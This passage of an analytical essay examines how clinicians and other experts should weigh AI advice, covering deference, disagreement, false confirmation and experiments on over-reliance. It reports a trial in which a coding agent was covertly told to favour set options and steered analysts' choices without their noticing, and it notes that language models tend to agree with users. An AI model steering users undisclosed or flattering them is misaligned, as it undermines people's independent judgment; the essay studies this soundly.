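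She still can't be sure her fact adds anything. A scan may show the effects of an illness that the patient has also described, so the output could already reflect the illness. Good hospital records can help settle this, as with the blood value.

The defeater is hardest to apply when the system did receive the information. Suppose the blood value was in the record the system processed, but the clinician can't tell whether it affected the output. She could run the case again without the value, or with a normal one, and see whether the output changes. This tells her whether the system is sensitive to the value, but not whether it weighs the value correctly. Lange suggests prompting the system for an updated assessment, which is easy to do with a chatbot. But language models tend to agree with their users, so asking "Haven't you overlooked the blood test?" may change the answer even if the test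 result doesn't justify a change. It would be better to start a new conversation with a neutral description of the case that includes the value.

General considerations are even harder, because a clinician who remembers that two drugs interact badly usually can't tell from a recommendation alone whether the system took this into account. So it matters what she should assume when she doesn't know. Constantin and Grundmann hold that her evidence no longer counts unless she has a reason to believe that the authority ignored it. Lange holds that it counts if it is "plausible" that the system did not consider it. If "plausible" only means "possible", almost any reason she has will count against an opaque system, and she will rarely defer. If it means that she needs some positive evidence of an omission, Lange's fourth defeater is nearly the same as Constantin and Grundmann's exception.

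The other three defeaters are also largely compatible with limited preemption. Constantin and Grundmann limit an expert's authority to her domain, and Grundmann lets laypeople count outside evidence against her, including disagreement from other experts. When no defeater applies, Lange's rule is to defer, so a clinician who follows it will often do exactly what a preemptionist would. Hauswald objects in *The Weaknesses of Weak Preemptionism* that some weakened forms of preemption cannot explain how a layperson could rationally keep disagreeing with an authority. Lange's rule can explain this, but only when a defeater applies.

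Lange also describes his view in a way that would make a larger difference. He says that users should integrate the output with their own reasons, which would apply even when nothing is wrong with the system. By weighing the two, the clinician whose examination conflicted with the output would move from 90% to 79% and put off the operation. His rule gives the same result only if her examination counts as evidence that the system did not consider, as it does in that example because the two were independent. If the system had already fully used her findings, both methods would leave her at 90%. The methods differ when the system has only partly used her findings, or when she doesn't know how far it has used them. To weigh them, she then has to estimate how much they add, whereas under the rule she decides only whether to defer.

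The rule may still be the better choice on a busy ward, since checking four conditions is much easier than estimating an overlap. It also requires the clinician to keep looking at the patient, because she can't notice an old operation if she has stopped asking about it. Lange hopes this will help prevent the loss of skill. But a clinician who doesn't look for defeaters won't find any, and will then defer on everything while appearing to follow the rule.

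A hospital can reduce this risk by checking some of the conditions itself. Before the system goes into use, the hospital can find out which patients the makers tested it on. It can also track the system's errors on each scanner and arrange second readings for the most serious cases. The clinician can then concentrate on facts she knows about the patient that the system probably lacks.

All this assumes that the system qualifies as an authority. Lange requires sustained accuracy in its domain, continuing checks on its reliability, and some means for users to detect defeaters. He thinks few current systems easily meet these requirements, though some narrow medical imaging systems with rigorous clinical validation come close. If a system does not meet them, the clinician should not defer to it by default. She should treat its output as evidence and decide how much weight to give it, even if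 she has no objection to it.

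## What disagreement and agreement with an AI adviser call for

A clinician who treats a system's output as evidence still has to decide what to do when it contradicts her judgment. Pozzi and colleagues apply three published answers to their hypothetical embolism case. The patient has a small clot and is stable, but he has a history of bleeding. The system recommends a full dose of anticoagulants, while Dr Parker would only monitor him.

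The decision is close. The hospital has used the system for more than five years, and its recommendations are about as good as those of human clinicians. Pozzi and colleagues know of no real system that chooses treatments for embolism, though several help to diagnose it. Some studies suggest that clots this small don't always need treatment, especially in patients who bleed easily, but the evidence is mixed. Other options include a short course of anticoagulants, which carries a lower risk of bleeding, and drugs that dissolve clots, which doctors reserve for exceptional cases.

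### Deferring to the system

Bjerring and Busch, whom Pozzi and colleagues quote, argue that a practitioner who honours her epistemic obligation "will align her medical verdict with that of the superior AI system". This worries them because they think it conflicts with patient-centred medicine. Grote and Berens reach a milder conclusion. They consider a dermatologist and an algorithm that classify a skin lesion differently but with similar confidence. They admit that the dermatologist can hardly judge how much weight to give the output without knowing how the algorithm arrived at it. But they think that deferring "would seem like a reasonable choice", because several experts' opinions probably went into training and validating the algorithm.

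These arguments have some force for a diagnosis. A doctor who contradicts an algorithm built on many specialists' opinions is in much the same position as one who contradicts the specialists. Deferring is also fast. But Bjerring and Busch's argument applies only to a system that is better than human clinicians, and Dr Parker's is only about as good as one. Even a system that was better on average might not be better for this patient, if Dr Parker knows something about him that the system has not used.

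Pozzi and colleagues think she does. She can see that the patient is stable, and he has told her about his bad experiences with anticoagulants. They also value clinicians' tacit knowledge, the "gut feeling" that comes from years of practice, and object that Bjerring and Busch treat it as at best an excuse for not following the system. But a gut feeling is a weaker reason than the other two, because it is hard to check whether the system has already taken into account whatever prompted it. Pozzi and colleagues also complain that researchers often exaggerate how well AI systems perform. That is a good reason to check a system's record before deferring to it, but it doesn't count against deferring to a system with a good record.

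Their description of the case leaves open whether the system has taken the patient's history into account, and the choice to defer depends on this. At one point they suppose that the system compares him with stable and otherwise healthy people who did best on a full dose. He has kidney disease and has bled before, so the comparison is a bad one and Dr Parker should not defer. But they also say that the system can tailor its advice to patients with a high risk of bleeding. If it did so here, his history is no reason to depart from the recommendation, because the system has already used it. Even someone who accepts the limited form of preemption would want her to find out which is true.

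### Letting the human overrule the system

The American Medical Association, the World Health Organization and the Montreal Declaration on responsible AI all hold that a human should be able to override an AI system or should make the final decision. Some laws require this too (see "Answering for a decision whose reasoning cannot be inspected"). The main argument is that someone must be responsible for the decision. Pozzi and colleagues add that human control can catch the system's errors and may make patients more willing to accept its use.

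Dr Parker may therefore withhold the drugs, but the guidelines do not cover whether she should. Pozzi and colleagues point out that a clinician with this power could override a reliable system merely because she dislikes algorithms. They give the example of Alton Towers, an English theme park, where five people suffered serious injuries on a roller coaster in 2015 because a human had overruled a computerised safety system. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, notes that human oversight depends on people reviewing AI outputs effectively and consistently, which they do not always do.

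Pozzi and colleagues also think that the overruling approach leaves no room for a middle option. After seeing the output, Dr Parker might decide to give the short course, which neither follows the recommendation nor ignores it. This criticism seems unfair, since a doctor who may override a system may also replace its recommendation with a third option. The guidelines settle who decides, which a hospital needs, but it also needs some account of what counts as a good reason to override. Pozzi and colleagues mention a version of human control that provides part of this account, in which people should override a system that does not reflect the moral reasons of those affected. The patient's fear of bleeding could be such a reason.

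### Calling in a second physician

In *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, Kempt and Nagel (2021) propose a "rule of disagreement" that requires a physician whose diagnosis conflicts with an AI system's to consult another physician.

Kempt and Nagel start from how doctors handle disagreements with each other. Two physicians who disagree can exchange reasons until one persuades the other or they conclude that they need more evidence. They also share responsibility for the result. A physician can give an AI system reasons, but it will not respond to them as reasons. Letting her adjust its settings would not help, because she could keep adjusting them until it agreed with her. In their view, a physician who disagrees with the system therefore cannot responsibly dismiss its output or adopt it, and bringing in a colleague resolves this difficulty.

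They support the rule with an analogy. A physician asks a colleague with an excellent record for a second opinion. He disagrees with her, but dies in an accident before they can discuss the case. Kempt and Nagel say we would not allow her to adopt his diagnosis, because he can no longer bear responsibility for it. But his death does not make the diagnosis less likely to be right. She should still become less sure of her own view, and if she follows his, she can answer for having relied on his record. The analogy shows that a living person must answer for the diagnosis, but that person could be the physician in charge.

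Still, the rule tells a clinician exactly what to do, and a hospital can easily check whether she did it. The rule could also save work in programmes such as German breast cancer screening, where a second expert checks the first one's reading, because the AI system could replace the second expert whenever it agreed with the first. Kempt and Nagel make an exception for places without doctors, where they think the need for care outweighs the worry about responsibility.

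Clinicians can get around the rule, however. Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, a blog post about their paper, concede that a physician might look at the system's diagnosis first and fit her own to it, leaving no disagreement to trigger a second opinion. They suggest systems that respond only after the physician has given a diagnosis. Beyond that, they rely on physicians to behave ethically.

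Dr Parker loses little by phoning a colleague for a second opinion while she watches the patient, because he is stable and her own plan is to wait. Pozzi and colleagues object that an embolism needs prompt treatment and a second opinion takes too long. This would be a strong objection if the patient were deteriorating.

Their better objection is that a second physician might recommend yet another treatment, leaving Dr Parker with three answers instead of two. A tie-breaker works well when there are only two possible answers, such as "disease present" and "disease absent", but this patient has at least four options. As Kempt and Nagel wrote it, the rule also covers only diagnoses, and Dr Parker and the system agree that there is a clot. Pozzi and colleagues extend it to treatments, but it then needs a threshold for what counts as a contradiction. Recommending a full dose clearly contradicts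 recommending no drugs, but it is less clear whether it contradicts a short course.

Most importantly, the rule prescribes the same remedy whatever the disagreement is about. If Dr Parker and the system differ because the patient dreads bleeding, she should talk to the patient, since a second doctor knows no more about that fear than she does.

### Finding the source of the disagreement

Pozzi and colleagues propose that clinicians respond to the source of a disagreement with an AI system instead of asking who has more authority. Of the sources they identify, three matter most here. The clinician and the system may have used different evidence, weighed the same evidence differently, or applied different values.

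Some invented figures for Dr Parker's patient show how these differ.

| Treatment | Risk of a dangerous further clot | Risk of a major bleed |
|---|---|---|
| No drugs | 4% | 1% |
| Short course | 2% | 3% |
| Full dose | 1% | 6% |

Let b be how bad a major bleed is compared with a dangerous clot, so that b = 1 means they are equally bad. The expected harm of a treatment, in percentage points, is then

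harm = (risk of a clot) + b × (risk of a bleed)

This comes to 4 + b for no drugs, 2 + 3b for the short course and 1 + 6b for the full dose. The full dose is best if b is below 1/3, the short course if b is between 1/3 and 1, and no drugs if b is above 1.

Suppose Dr Parker and the system both use these figures, but the system's design implies a b of 0.25, while for this patient b is 1.5. The system will recommend the full dose and Dr Parker will recommend no drugs. Another scan would not help, because they don't differ on any fact. Pozzi and colleagues observe that both recommendations could come from risk aversion, since the system's avoids the risk of a clot and Dr Parker's avoids the risk of a bleed. So their suggestion that disagreement should make clinicians more cautious gives Dr Parker little guidance. She has to know which outcome to be cautious about, and the patient can help her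 decide.

Now suppose they agree on values, with b at 0.6, but nobody entered the patient's bleeding history. The system therefore uses an ordinary patient's risks of a bleed, say 0.3% without drugs, 1% on the short course and 2% on the full dose. The expected harms are then about 4.2, 2.6 and 2.2, so it recommends the full dose. With his history included, they are 4.6, 3.8 and 4.6, and the short course is best. Here Dr Parker should enter the missing history and run the system again. She may end up with a treatment that neither she nor the system had recommended.

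In a third version, the system has the patient's history, which includes one bleed eight years ago. The system treats the bleed as a minor risk factor, while Dr Parker thinks it triples the patient's risk of bleeding on the full dose. One of them may be wrong, and hospital records on similar patients could show which. If there are no such records, a gastroenterologist may know how much an old bleed matters. A second opinion is useful here if it comes from someone who knows about the point in dispute.

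Pozzi and colleagues list many other possible responses. A clinician can suspend her judgment and reconsider, or repeat a test to check the result. She can revise part of a diagnosis, such as the stage of a cancer, without doubting that the patient has cancer. She can also postpone treatment, adjust a dose, change the type of treatment or refer the patient to another specialist.

They present the short course as a middle way that takes the system's output seriously, but being in the middle is not a reason to choose it. If the short course left a 3.5% risk of a clot and a 4% risk of a bleed, its expected harm would be 3.5 + 4b. No value of b would then make it the best option, and at b = 0.6 it would be worse than both original recommendations. Dr Parker needs evidence that the short course suits this patient, and her disagreement with the system is not evidence of that.

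This approach applies revisable deliberation to a disagreement, because the source of the disagreement indicates what to reopen. Dr Parker has reason to reopen the facts if evidence is missing, but only the patient's goals if the difference is one of values. She and the patient can also revise the decision later. Pozzi and colleagues hold that a disagreement about treatment gives her a duty to be transparent with him and to keep monitoring him. If they decide against drugs, she should tell him that the system recommended them and agree with him on what could lead them to start treatment, such as a fall in his oxygen level or an ultrasound that finds another clot in his leg.

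But to find the source, she has to know something about how the system reached its recommendation. Pozzi and colleagues note that the more kinds of evidence a system can process, the harder it becomes to tell which factors counted. Dr Parker can check whether someone entered the bleeding history, but she probably can't work out the system's b from a single recommendation, so she may be unable to tell a difference in values from a difference in weights (see "What is lost when the adviser's reasoning cannot be inspected").

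### Guidance for a clinician in a hurry

Pozzi and colleagues conclude that medicine should not have a standard protocol for all disagreements with AI systems, because these disagreements have too many different sources and both sides may be wrong. They leave more explicit criteria to future research.

This is unhelpful to a clinician with six other patients waiting. If she has to analyse every disagreement from scratch, she will probably fall back on a habit, such as always trusting herself or always following the system. Her hospital can check whether she called a second physician, but it can hardly check whether she gave a disagreement the nuanced attention it deserved. If something goes wrong, she may be unable to show that she acted reasonably, and the hospital won't learn much from it.

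A hospital can meet most of this objection by standardising the questions and leaving the answers open. When a clinician disagrees with the system, she could ask whether she knows something the system didn't have, whether the patient's wishes would settle the matter, and how much harm waiting an hour would do. If the answers don't reveal the source of the disagreement, she can fall back on Kempt and Nagel's rule and call a colleague. If there is no time for that, she follows a default the hospital has chosen in advance for that condition. This approach is compatible with what Pozzi and colleagues say about the variety of disagreements, since it doesn't fix whose judgment prevails.

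If clinicians recorded the source of each disagreement in a word or two, the hospital could also audit their overrides by source. Suppose they override 200 of the system's diagnoses in a year and are right in 114 cases, or 57%. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the overrides do more good than harm. But clinicians might have been right in 90 of the 120 cases where they named a fact the system lacked, and in only 24 of the 80 where they read the same evidence differently. The hospital should then encourage overrides based on missing facts and discourage the others, which it couldn't have learned from the total.

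Treatments are harder to audit this way, because a patient who bleeds may still have received the right drug. But the hospital can check whether the clinician asked the patient what he wanted and wrote down what would be reasons to reconsider the decision.

### When the clinician and the system agree

Suppose Dr Parker had also wanted to give the full dose because she had overlooked the patient's bleeding history, which nobody had entered into the system. She and the system would have agreed, and the patient would have received the drug without further questions. Kempt and Nagel's rule would have allowed this, since they say that when the system confirms the physician's diagnosis, "no further steps need to be taken".

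Jongsma and Sand reply in *Agree to disagree* (2022) that agreement needs as much justification as disagreement. Two people can reach the same conclusion for different reasons or by coincidence, and a physician can't tell whether a colleague's agreement supports her view until she knows his reasons. For example, Dr Parker might decide against drugs because the clot is small, while a system recommends the same because it has missed the clot. They would agree on the treatment for now, but only Dr Parker would know there is a clot to monitor.

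Jongsma and Sand argue that Kempt and Nagel's reasoning would require a second physician even when an AI system agrees with the first, because physicians usually can't find out why it agrees. The system would then make diagnosis slower, which they regard as a considerable reason to reject the rule. They accept that opacity matters less for relatively simple diagnostic tasks, such as recognising skin cancer by its appearance. Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, in *AI and XAI Second Opinion*, read Jongsma and Sand as recommending a second human opinion in every case, but Jongsma and Sand consider this an unwelcome consequence of the rule. They would rather make systems easier to interpret and train physicians to monitor the systems' accuracy and the quality of their data.

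Researchers call it false confirmation when a clinician and an AI system agree and are both wrong. Rosenbacke (2025) studied it in a doctoral thesis, *Cognitive Challenges in Human-AI Collaboration*, with 11 physicians who each diagnosed ten children with possible recurrent ear infections. The physicians gave their own diagnosis, then saw an AI system's diagnosis, and then an explanation for it. Rosenbacke set the system to be wrong in 40% of cases. False confirmation occurred in 22% of diagnoses, and none of the physicians questioned the system's agreement when they first saw it. The explanations led a physician to question the diagnosis in only one case out of 48. One physician said it would be foolish to change anything when they had been "right from the beginning".

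The study is small, and the 22% largely reflects how often Rosenbacke made the system err. To estimate the rate elsewhere, he and his co-authors multiply the two error rates:

Pr(both wrong) = (1 − p_A) × (1 − p_H)

where p_A and p_H are again the accuracies of the system and the human. If both are right 80% of the time, both will be wrong in 4% of cases. They conclude that false confirmation plausibly reduces diagnostic accuracy by between 5% and 30% in practice. But the formula gives 30% only if the physician or the system is wrong more than half the time. And false confirmation doesn't reduce accuracy compared with a physician working alone, because she had already made the mistake. It does harm by making her surer of it, or by replacing another check that would have caught it, such as the second reader in breast cancer screening.

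The formula also assumes that errors are independent, which a larger dataset contradicts. Wies, Hauser and Brinker (2024), in their *Reply to* a comment by Rosenbacke and two colleagues, report how 109 clinicians distinguished melanomas from harmless moles. The clinicians judged the same lesions in several rounds at least two weeks apart, first alone and later with an AI system that explained its outputs. Their unaided diagnoses compare with the system's as follows:

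| | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Clinician right** | 853 | 146 |
| **Clinician wrong** | 359 | 150 |

The clinicians were wrong in 34% of cases and the system in 20%, so if their errors had been statistically independent, both would have been wrong about 100 times. Both were wrong 150 times, probably because some lesions are hard for everyone. Wies and colleagues say that the clinicians' correctness was independent of the system's, because the clinicians made their initial diagnoses without its advice. That kept the system from influencing them, but it did not make the errors statistically independent.

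Kempt and Nagel are right that agreement is evidence. The clinicians were right 66% of the time on their own, but 85% of the time when the system agreed with them. Still, about one in seven agreed diagnoses was wrong, and the clinicians kept their mistake in 131 of those 150 cases. Those 131 errors made up about a third of all the errors that remained after the clinicians had seen the system's output. In Rosenbacke's study, such false confirmation accounted for more than two-thirds of errors.

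Most diagnoses that a clinician and the system agree on are right, so a clinician needs a specific reason to abandon one. In the melanoma data, clinicians changed a diagnosis 77 times after the system had confirmed it, and 58 of those changes replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Some of the changes may have come from looking at the same lesion again weeks later rather than from deliberate scrutiny.

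Having a second physician review every agreement would not help much either. The odds that an agreed diagnosis was right were 853 to 150, or nearly 6 to 1. If a typical clinician from the study then disagreed with it, and her errors were independent of the others', the odds would fall to about 3 to 1, so the agreed diagnosis would still probably be right. But if the others had called the lesion harmless, her disagreement could justify a biopsy, because missing a melanoma is much worse than removing a mole unnecessarily.

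Whether to get a second opinion should therefore depend on more than whether the clinician and the system agree. Rosenbacke and his co-authors recommend deciding by the uncertainty of the case, the medical stakes and the patient's wishes, whether or not the two agree. They also recommend that clinicians make a diagnosis before seeing the system's and check whether its explanation relies on the same factors as their own reasoning. This is sensible but may not be enough, since the physicians in Rosenbacke's study had decided first and seen explanations, yet still accepted nearly every false confirmation.

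Their remaining suggestion is an on-screen reminder that the system may be wrong even when it agrees, though they knew of no test of this. The experiments in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* offer some indirect support, because warnings made people less likely to take on an AI system's bias. However, the participants were not medical experts, and clinicians who see the same message forty times a day may stop reading it. A more specific question would probably work better. Before giving a full dose of anticoagulants, Dr Parker could ask herself what fact would make both her and the system wrong. An obvious candidate is a past bleed, which she can ask the patient about in a few seconds.

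The table matches each source of disagreement to a response, and its last row covers agreement.

| Source | Response | For the embolism patient |
|---|---|---|
| Different evidence | Supply or look for what is missing, then judge again | Enter his bleeding history and rerun the system |
| Different weights | Check records of similar patients, repeat a doubtful test or ask a relevant specialist | Ask a gastroenterologist how much an old bleed matters |
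| Different values | Ask the patient | Find out how he compares a bleed with another clot |
| Unclear | Suspend judgment for a fixed time and call a colleague, or use the hospital's default if there is no time | Monitor him and phone a colleague within the hour |
| No disagreement, but high stakes | Look for a fact that would make both wrong | Ask about past bleeding before giving the full dose |

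## Do people who work with AI still judge for themselves?

A clinician needs her own judgment to find the source of a disagreement with an AI system, or a fact that would make both her and the system wrong. Experiments have found that some people who work with AI follow advice they should have rejected (over-reliance), while others reject advice they should have followed (under-reliance).

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone summarised the earlier evidence in a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone. Results were worse for choosing between options than for creating something. The experiments were published between 2020 and 2023, before AI agents were common. A later comparison of medical studies by Campagner and colleagues gave mixed results. Comparisons like these can't show whether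 people judged for themselves, since someone who blindly copies a good system does well.

### When both options are reasonable

Experts who hand work to an AI agent, a system that carries out many steps by itself, usually expect to keep the important decisions. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomised trial that tested this expectation. Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, asked 50 professional analysts to use its programming agent, Claude Code, to evaluate an advice programme for farms in a fictional cooperative and recommend whether to expand it. All had experience in causal inference, which means using data to find out what causes what.

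Each analyst had to make four decisions about method before reaching a recommendation, each with two defensible options. For example, they could measure the programme's success by crop yield per hectare or by yield relative to operating costs (Turner, 2026, *AI advice and expert judgment*). Without telling the analysts, the researchers picked one option at random for each decision and instructed the agent to favour it. According to *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, a Romanian news report by Mediafax, the agent had to argue for this option without misrepresenting the data and change its position if the evidence contradicted it.

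The analysts chose the favoured option in 86% of decisions. They would have done so about half the time if the agent had had no influence, because the researchers drew the options at random. One can measure the influence by comparing how often analysts chose an option when the agent favoured it and when it favoured the alternative:

86% − 14% = 72 percentage points

So in about seven decisions out of ten, the analyst would probably have chosen differently if the agent had favoured the other option.

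The usual measures of over-reliance would have missed this because they count how often people follow incorrect advice, and here neither option was incorrect. Randomising the agent's preference lets researchers measure how much the agent affected the choice without knowing the right answer. Many medical decisions also have more than one reasonable option, so a hospital that checked its system only for errors could miss that the system was steering those decisions.

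People who followed the agent may still have used their own judgment. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic*, an Italian news report, points out that people can be persuaded by a sound argument without giving up their intellectual independence. If two methods are equally good, an analyst can reasonably take the agent's suggestion. But if thousands of analysts use the same agent, it may push them all towards the same method, whereas human colleagues favour different methods, so their influence partly cancels out across a profession. The options may also serve different people's interests, as when one treatment offers a longer life and another a more comfortable one.

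Analysts who had stated a preference before the agent made its case were harder to sway. They switched in 60% of cases when the agent favoured the other option, and in 6% when it favoured the same one. The agent's preference was random, so it would have matched theirs about half the time, and they ended up with the option it favoured in about (60 + 94)/2 = 77% of decisions. This is lower than the overall 86%, but analysts weren't assigned to state a preference first, so those who did may have been the ones with the strongest views.

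When they explained their decisions afterwards, 77% of the analysts repeated the agent's arguments at least once, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% said the arguments came from it. About half of those who answered a final questionnaire rated the recommendation as more their own work than the agent's. A supervisor who asked an analyst for her reasons, to check that she had thought for herself, might therefore hear the agent's reasons without knowing it. The analysts may not have been hiding anything. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an older experiment in which researchers gave estate agents manipulated asking prices. The prices swayed the estate agents as much as students, but the students admitted it, while most of the estate agents insisted they had relied on the property and their professional judgment.

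The agent influenced the final recommendation less than it influenced the choices of method. When it favoured expanding the programme to all farms, 54% of the analysts recommended this, compared with 36% when it did not. This difference of 18 percentage points is a quarter of that for the choices of method, and in a sample of 50 it amounts to four or five people. TecnoAndroid gives p-values for the effect on the recommendation as a whole, which could also be to prolong the programme. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if the agent's preference had no effect. It was 0.037 in the unadjusted analysis and 0.069 in the main one, which adjusted for differences between the analysts, so the main result is not statistically significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. Both analyses tested only for an effect in the expected direction, and testing for effects in either direction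 would roughly double the p-values.

According to Mediafax, the researchers' explanation is that the recommendation depended more on the numerical results and on an effectiveness threshold set for the programme. This is only partly reassuring, because the choice of method can affect the numbers. Suppose the threshold is a 5% improvement, and yields rose by 7% per hectare but by only 3% relative to costs. An agent that persuades the analyst to measure yield per hectare would largely settle the recommendation without arguing for it.

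The agent may also have helped. Eleven other analysts chose to work without it. They took a median of 90 minutes, compared with 65 for those who used it, and six of the 11 made serious errors of method, compared with three of the 50. But they were less experienced on average, which may explain some of the difference.

UA.News' *Analysts chose AI’s position in 86% of cases* mentions two limits that Anthropic acknowledges: the trial covered a single task, and the researchers had deliberately set the agents to favour an option. An ordinary agent might argue less persistently, although its training may still make it favour some methods over others. The trial also didn't compare the agent with a human colleague making the same arguments. Although the result is unflattering to Anthropic's product, the company was studying its own work, so an independent team should repeat the trial.

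Influence of this kind is much milder than a complete loss of judgment. In a separate study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic looked for signs that the AI's influence could fundamentally compromise a user's own judgment. It found them in about one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 conversations.

### Giving up on "I don't know"

Before people can hold a decision open, they have to notice that they don't know enough to make it. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether AI makes people less likely to notice this, in five experiments with 3,132 participants. Participants were asked six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated film, and could always decline to answer. Some had access to a chatbot's answers. The researchers had chosen questions that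 this chatbot nearly always got wrong.

In the first two experiments, participants without AI declined to answer 36% and 44% of the questions, while those who could consult the chatbot declined 6% and 3%. The other three experiments also varied whether money was at stake. Participants in the paid groups earned ten cents for each correct answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining. In the last experiment, the chatbot's answer appeared without participants asking for it.

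| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 (a reminder of the stakes at each question) | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 (a reminder of the stakes at each question) | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 (AI answers appear unasked) | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
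| 4 (AI answers appear unasked) | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Under this payment scheme, people should decline to answer whenever they think their answer is more likely to be wrong than right. In the third experiment, participants without AI got 27% of the questions right and 32% wrong, losing about 3 cents each over the six questions. Those with AI got 16% right and 76% wrong, losing about 36 cents each. Both groups would have done better to decline every question.

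Participants with AI were also surer of their answers. In the second experiment, without money at stake, they rated their confidence at 76 out of 100 on average, compared with 30 for those without AI. AI doesn't have this effect on everyone, though. *Beyond Black Boxes* describes a randomised experiment in which 976 managers worked on strategy with a specialised AI system, with the general model GPT-4o, or without AI. Experienced managers did better work without becoming overconfident. Highly educated managers became more confident, but their work was no better.

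Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the participants can't have been delegating sensibly, because the advice was usually wrong. But the participants didn't know that the researchers had picked questions to trip up the chatbot. When the researchers tested three newer models, all of them failed on the hardest question but often got the others right, so someone used to such models could reasonably have expected a correct answer. People also tend to stop saying "I don't know" after looking something up, whatever source they use. None of the experiments presented the same wrong answers as coming from a person or a search engine, so we can't tell how much of the effect is specific to AI.

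The drop in correct answers is harder to dismiss, because participants with AI answered more questions than the others but got fewer right. Some of them must have abandoned correct answers they would have given on their own. No one has tested whether people are just as unwilling to decline to answer when the AI is usually correct, or when a mistake could hurt a patient.

### Doctors with a failing system

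*A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) summarises a trial, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026, in which 48 physicians used an AI system to classify heart sounds. While the physicians were using it, the researchers lowered the system's accuracy in steps from 90% to 60%, then to 50% and finally to zero. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only six mentioned unprompted that the system had got worse, and only 18 said so when the researchers asked them directly.

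In the last block, the system was wrong about every case, but the physicians still answered correctly in about 58% of cases, so they were not simply copying it. Measuring how much the system harmed their accuracy would require comparing this figure with how well they do unaided. Most of them did not notice that the system as a whole was failing.

Some arithmetic suggests why this is hard to notice. Suppose that each case has two possible answers and that a physician is right 70% of the time on her own, independently of the system. When the system is 90% accurate, they disagree in 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 34% of cases. When its accuracy falls to 60%, they disagree in 46%. Over 20 cases, she would see about nine disagreements instead of seven, a difference few people would notice. If she learned the correct diagnoses afterwards, she would see eight errors by the system instead of two, but she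 usually learns them too late or not at all.

A popular remedy is to have people form their own view before they see the advice. In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this, as well as making people wait for the advice or ask for it. These measures reduced over-reliance compared with showing people the advice and an explanation straight away, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

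In the heart-sound trial, one group also formed their own view first, but there was no sign that this helped. In the last block they were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for physicians who saw the system's answer first. With so few participants, a gap in a single block could be due to chance. Committing to a view probably helps most when the view is a good one. A physician who is unsure what she heard can only guess, and if the system agrees with a wrong guess, she may become more certain of it, as the physicians in Rosenbacke's study of ear infections did.

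The trial tested one skill in a laboratory, 38% of participants were still in training, and real systems rarely fail so abruptly. The paper presents its findings as initial evidence. But more experienced doctors might not have done better. In another study, described by The Transmitter, 50 professionals read mammograms with and without computer-aided detection. The six most skilled readers were significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used the software.

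### Ignoring good advice

"Algorithm aversion" is psychologists' term for people's reluctance to use a formula or a computer's advice. In a 2015 paper, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to rely on it, even if they had also seen it outperform a human forecaster.

Experts seem especially prone to relying too little on AI advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence. Professional forecasters relied less on an algorithm's advice than laypeople did, and their accuracy suffered. Experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis, and those who dismissed the advice were more likely to be wrong. In a field study of three hospital departments, radiologists in two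 stopped using the AI outputs because reconciling them with their own readings took too much work.

People like these become less accurate if they override the system whenever they feel sure. For example, the radiologists who read knee scans in Campagner and colleagues' data would have done better if they had overridden it less.

Even research known for its warnings about over-reliance found large gains from good advice. Shaw and Nave, two researchers at the Wharton School, ran three experiments in which 1,372 people solved puzzles designed to mislead intuition. They use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer without checking it. According to Clubic's *Un ingénieur de Claude Code alerte sur les compétences*, a French news report, having an assistant raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 15 when it was wrong. If those effects stay the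 same however often the assistant is right, having one raises average accuracy as long as

25q > 15(1 − q), that is, q > 37.5%

where q is the share of questions it gets right. Most people would pass up a considerable benefit if they avoided such an assistant to protect their independence. But a good average is little comfort if the errors fall on the most serious cases.

These findings seem to conflict with the film quiz. People readily followed a bad adviser in the quiz, but in the ten datasets in *Beyond AI advice* they adopted only about a third of the correct advice that contradicted them. This may be because the datasets record cases where people had their own answer to defend, while many quiz participants probably had none. The adviser's form may matter too, because a chatbot answers in fluent sentences and an agent gives reasons for its recommendation, while many older systems only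 output a label or a score. Anthropic's analysts followed the agent despite their expertise, but they had little reason to resist it when both options were sound. No single experiment has varied all of these factors, so this explanation is tentative.

### Advisers that stay silent

If experts tire of reconciling advice with their own judgment, a system could advise them less often. The new experiment by Wolczynski and colleagues tested how people respond to less frequent advice. Participants made a series of personal finance decisions with an AI adviser, which advised one group on every decision and abstained on some decisions for the other. The researchers told the second group that the adviser was selective, but chose at random when it would abstain. The advice was equally good in both groups, so any difference in how people responded came from the abstentions and what participants had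 been told about them.

People who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance accepted more of the advice when the system sometimes abstained, while other participants tended to accept less. The difference seems to come from the effort of dealing with advice. Confident participants had to check each recommendation against their own opinion, so they had less work when the system abstained. The others wanted help with the decisions and had to make them alone when it gave no advice. When the system always advised, the confident participants accepted less of its advice as the experiment went on, although the advice remained good. This decline was smaller when the system sometimes abstained.

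"Expertise" here means how expert participants thought they were, which may differ from how much they knew. Wolczynski and colleagues also found signs, which they call exploratory, that abstaining made the confident participants more accurate. Because the advice was always appropriate, the experiment can't show whether these participants would also have accepted more bad advice. The result could be useful to a hospital that wants its specialists to take more notice of a reliable system, but it gives no reason to expect that the specialists would get better at spotting the system's errors.

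### Losing the skill to judge

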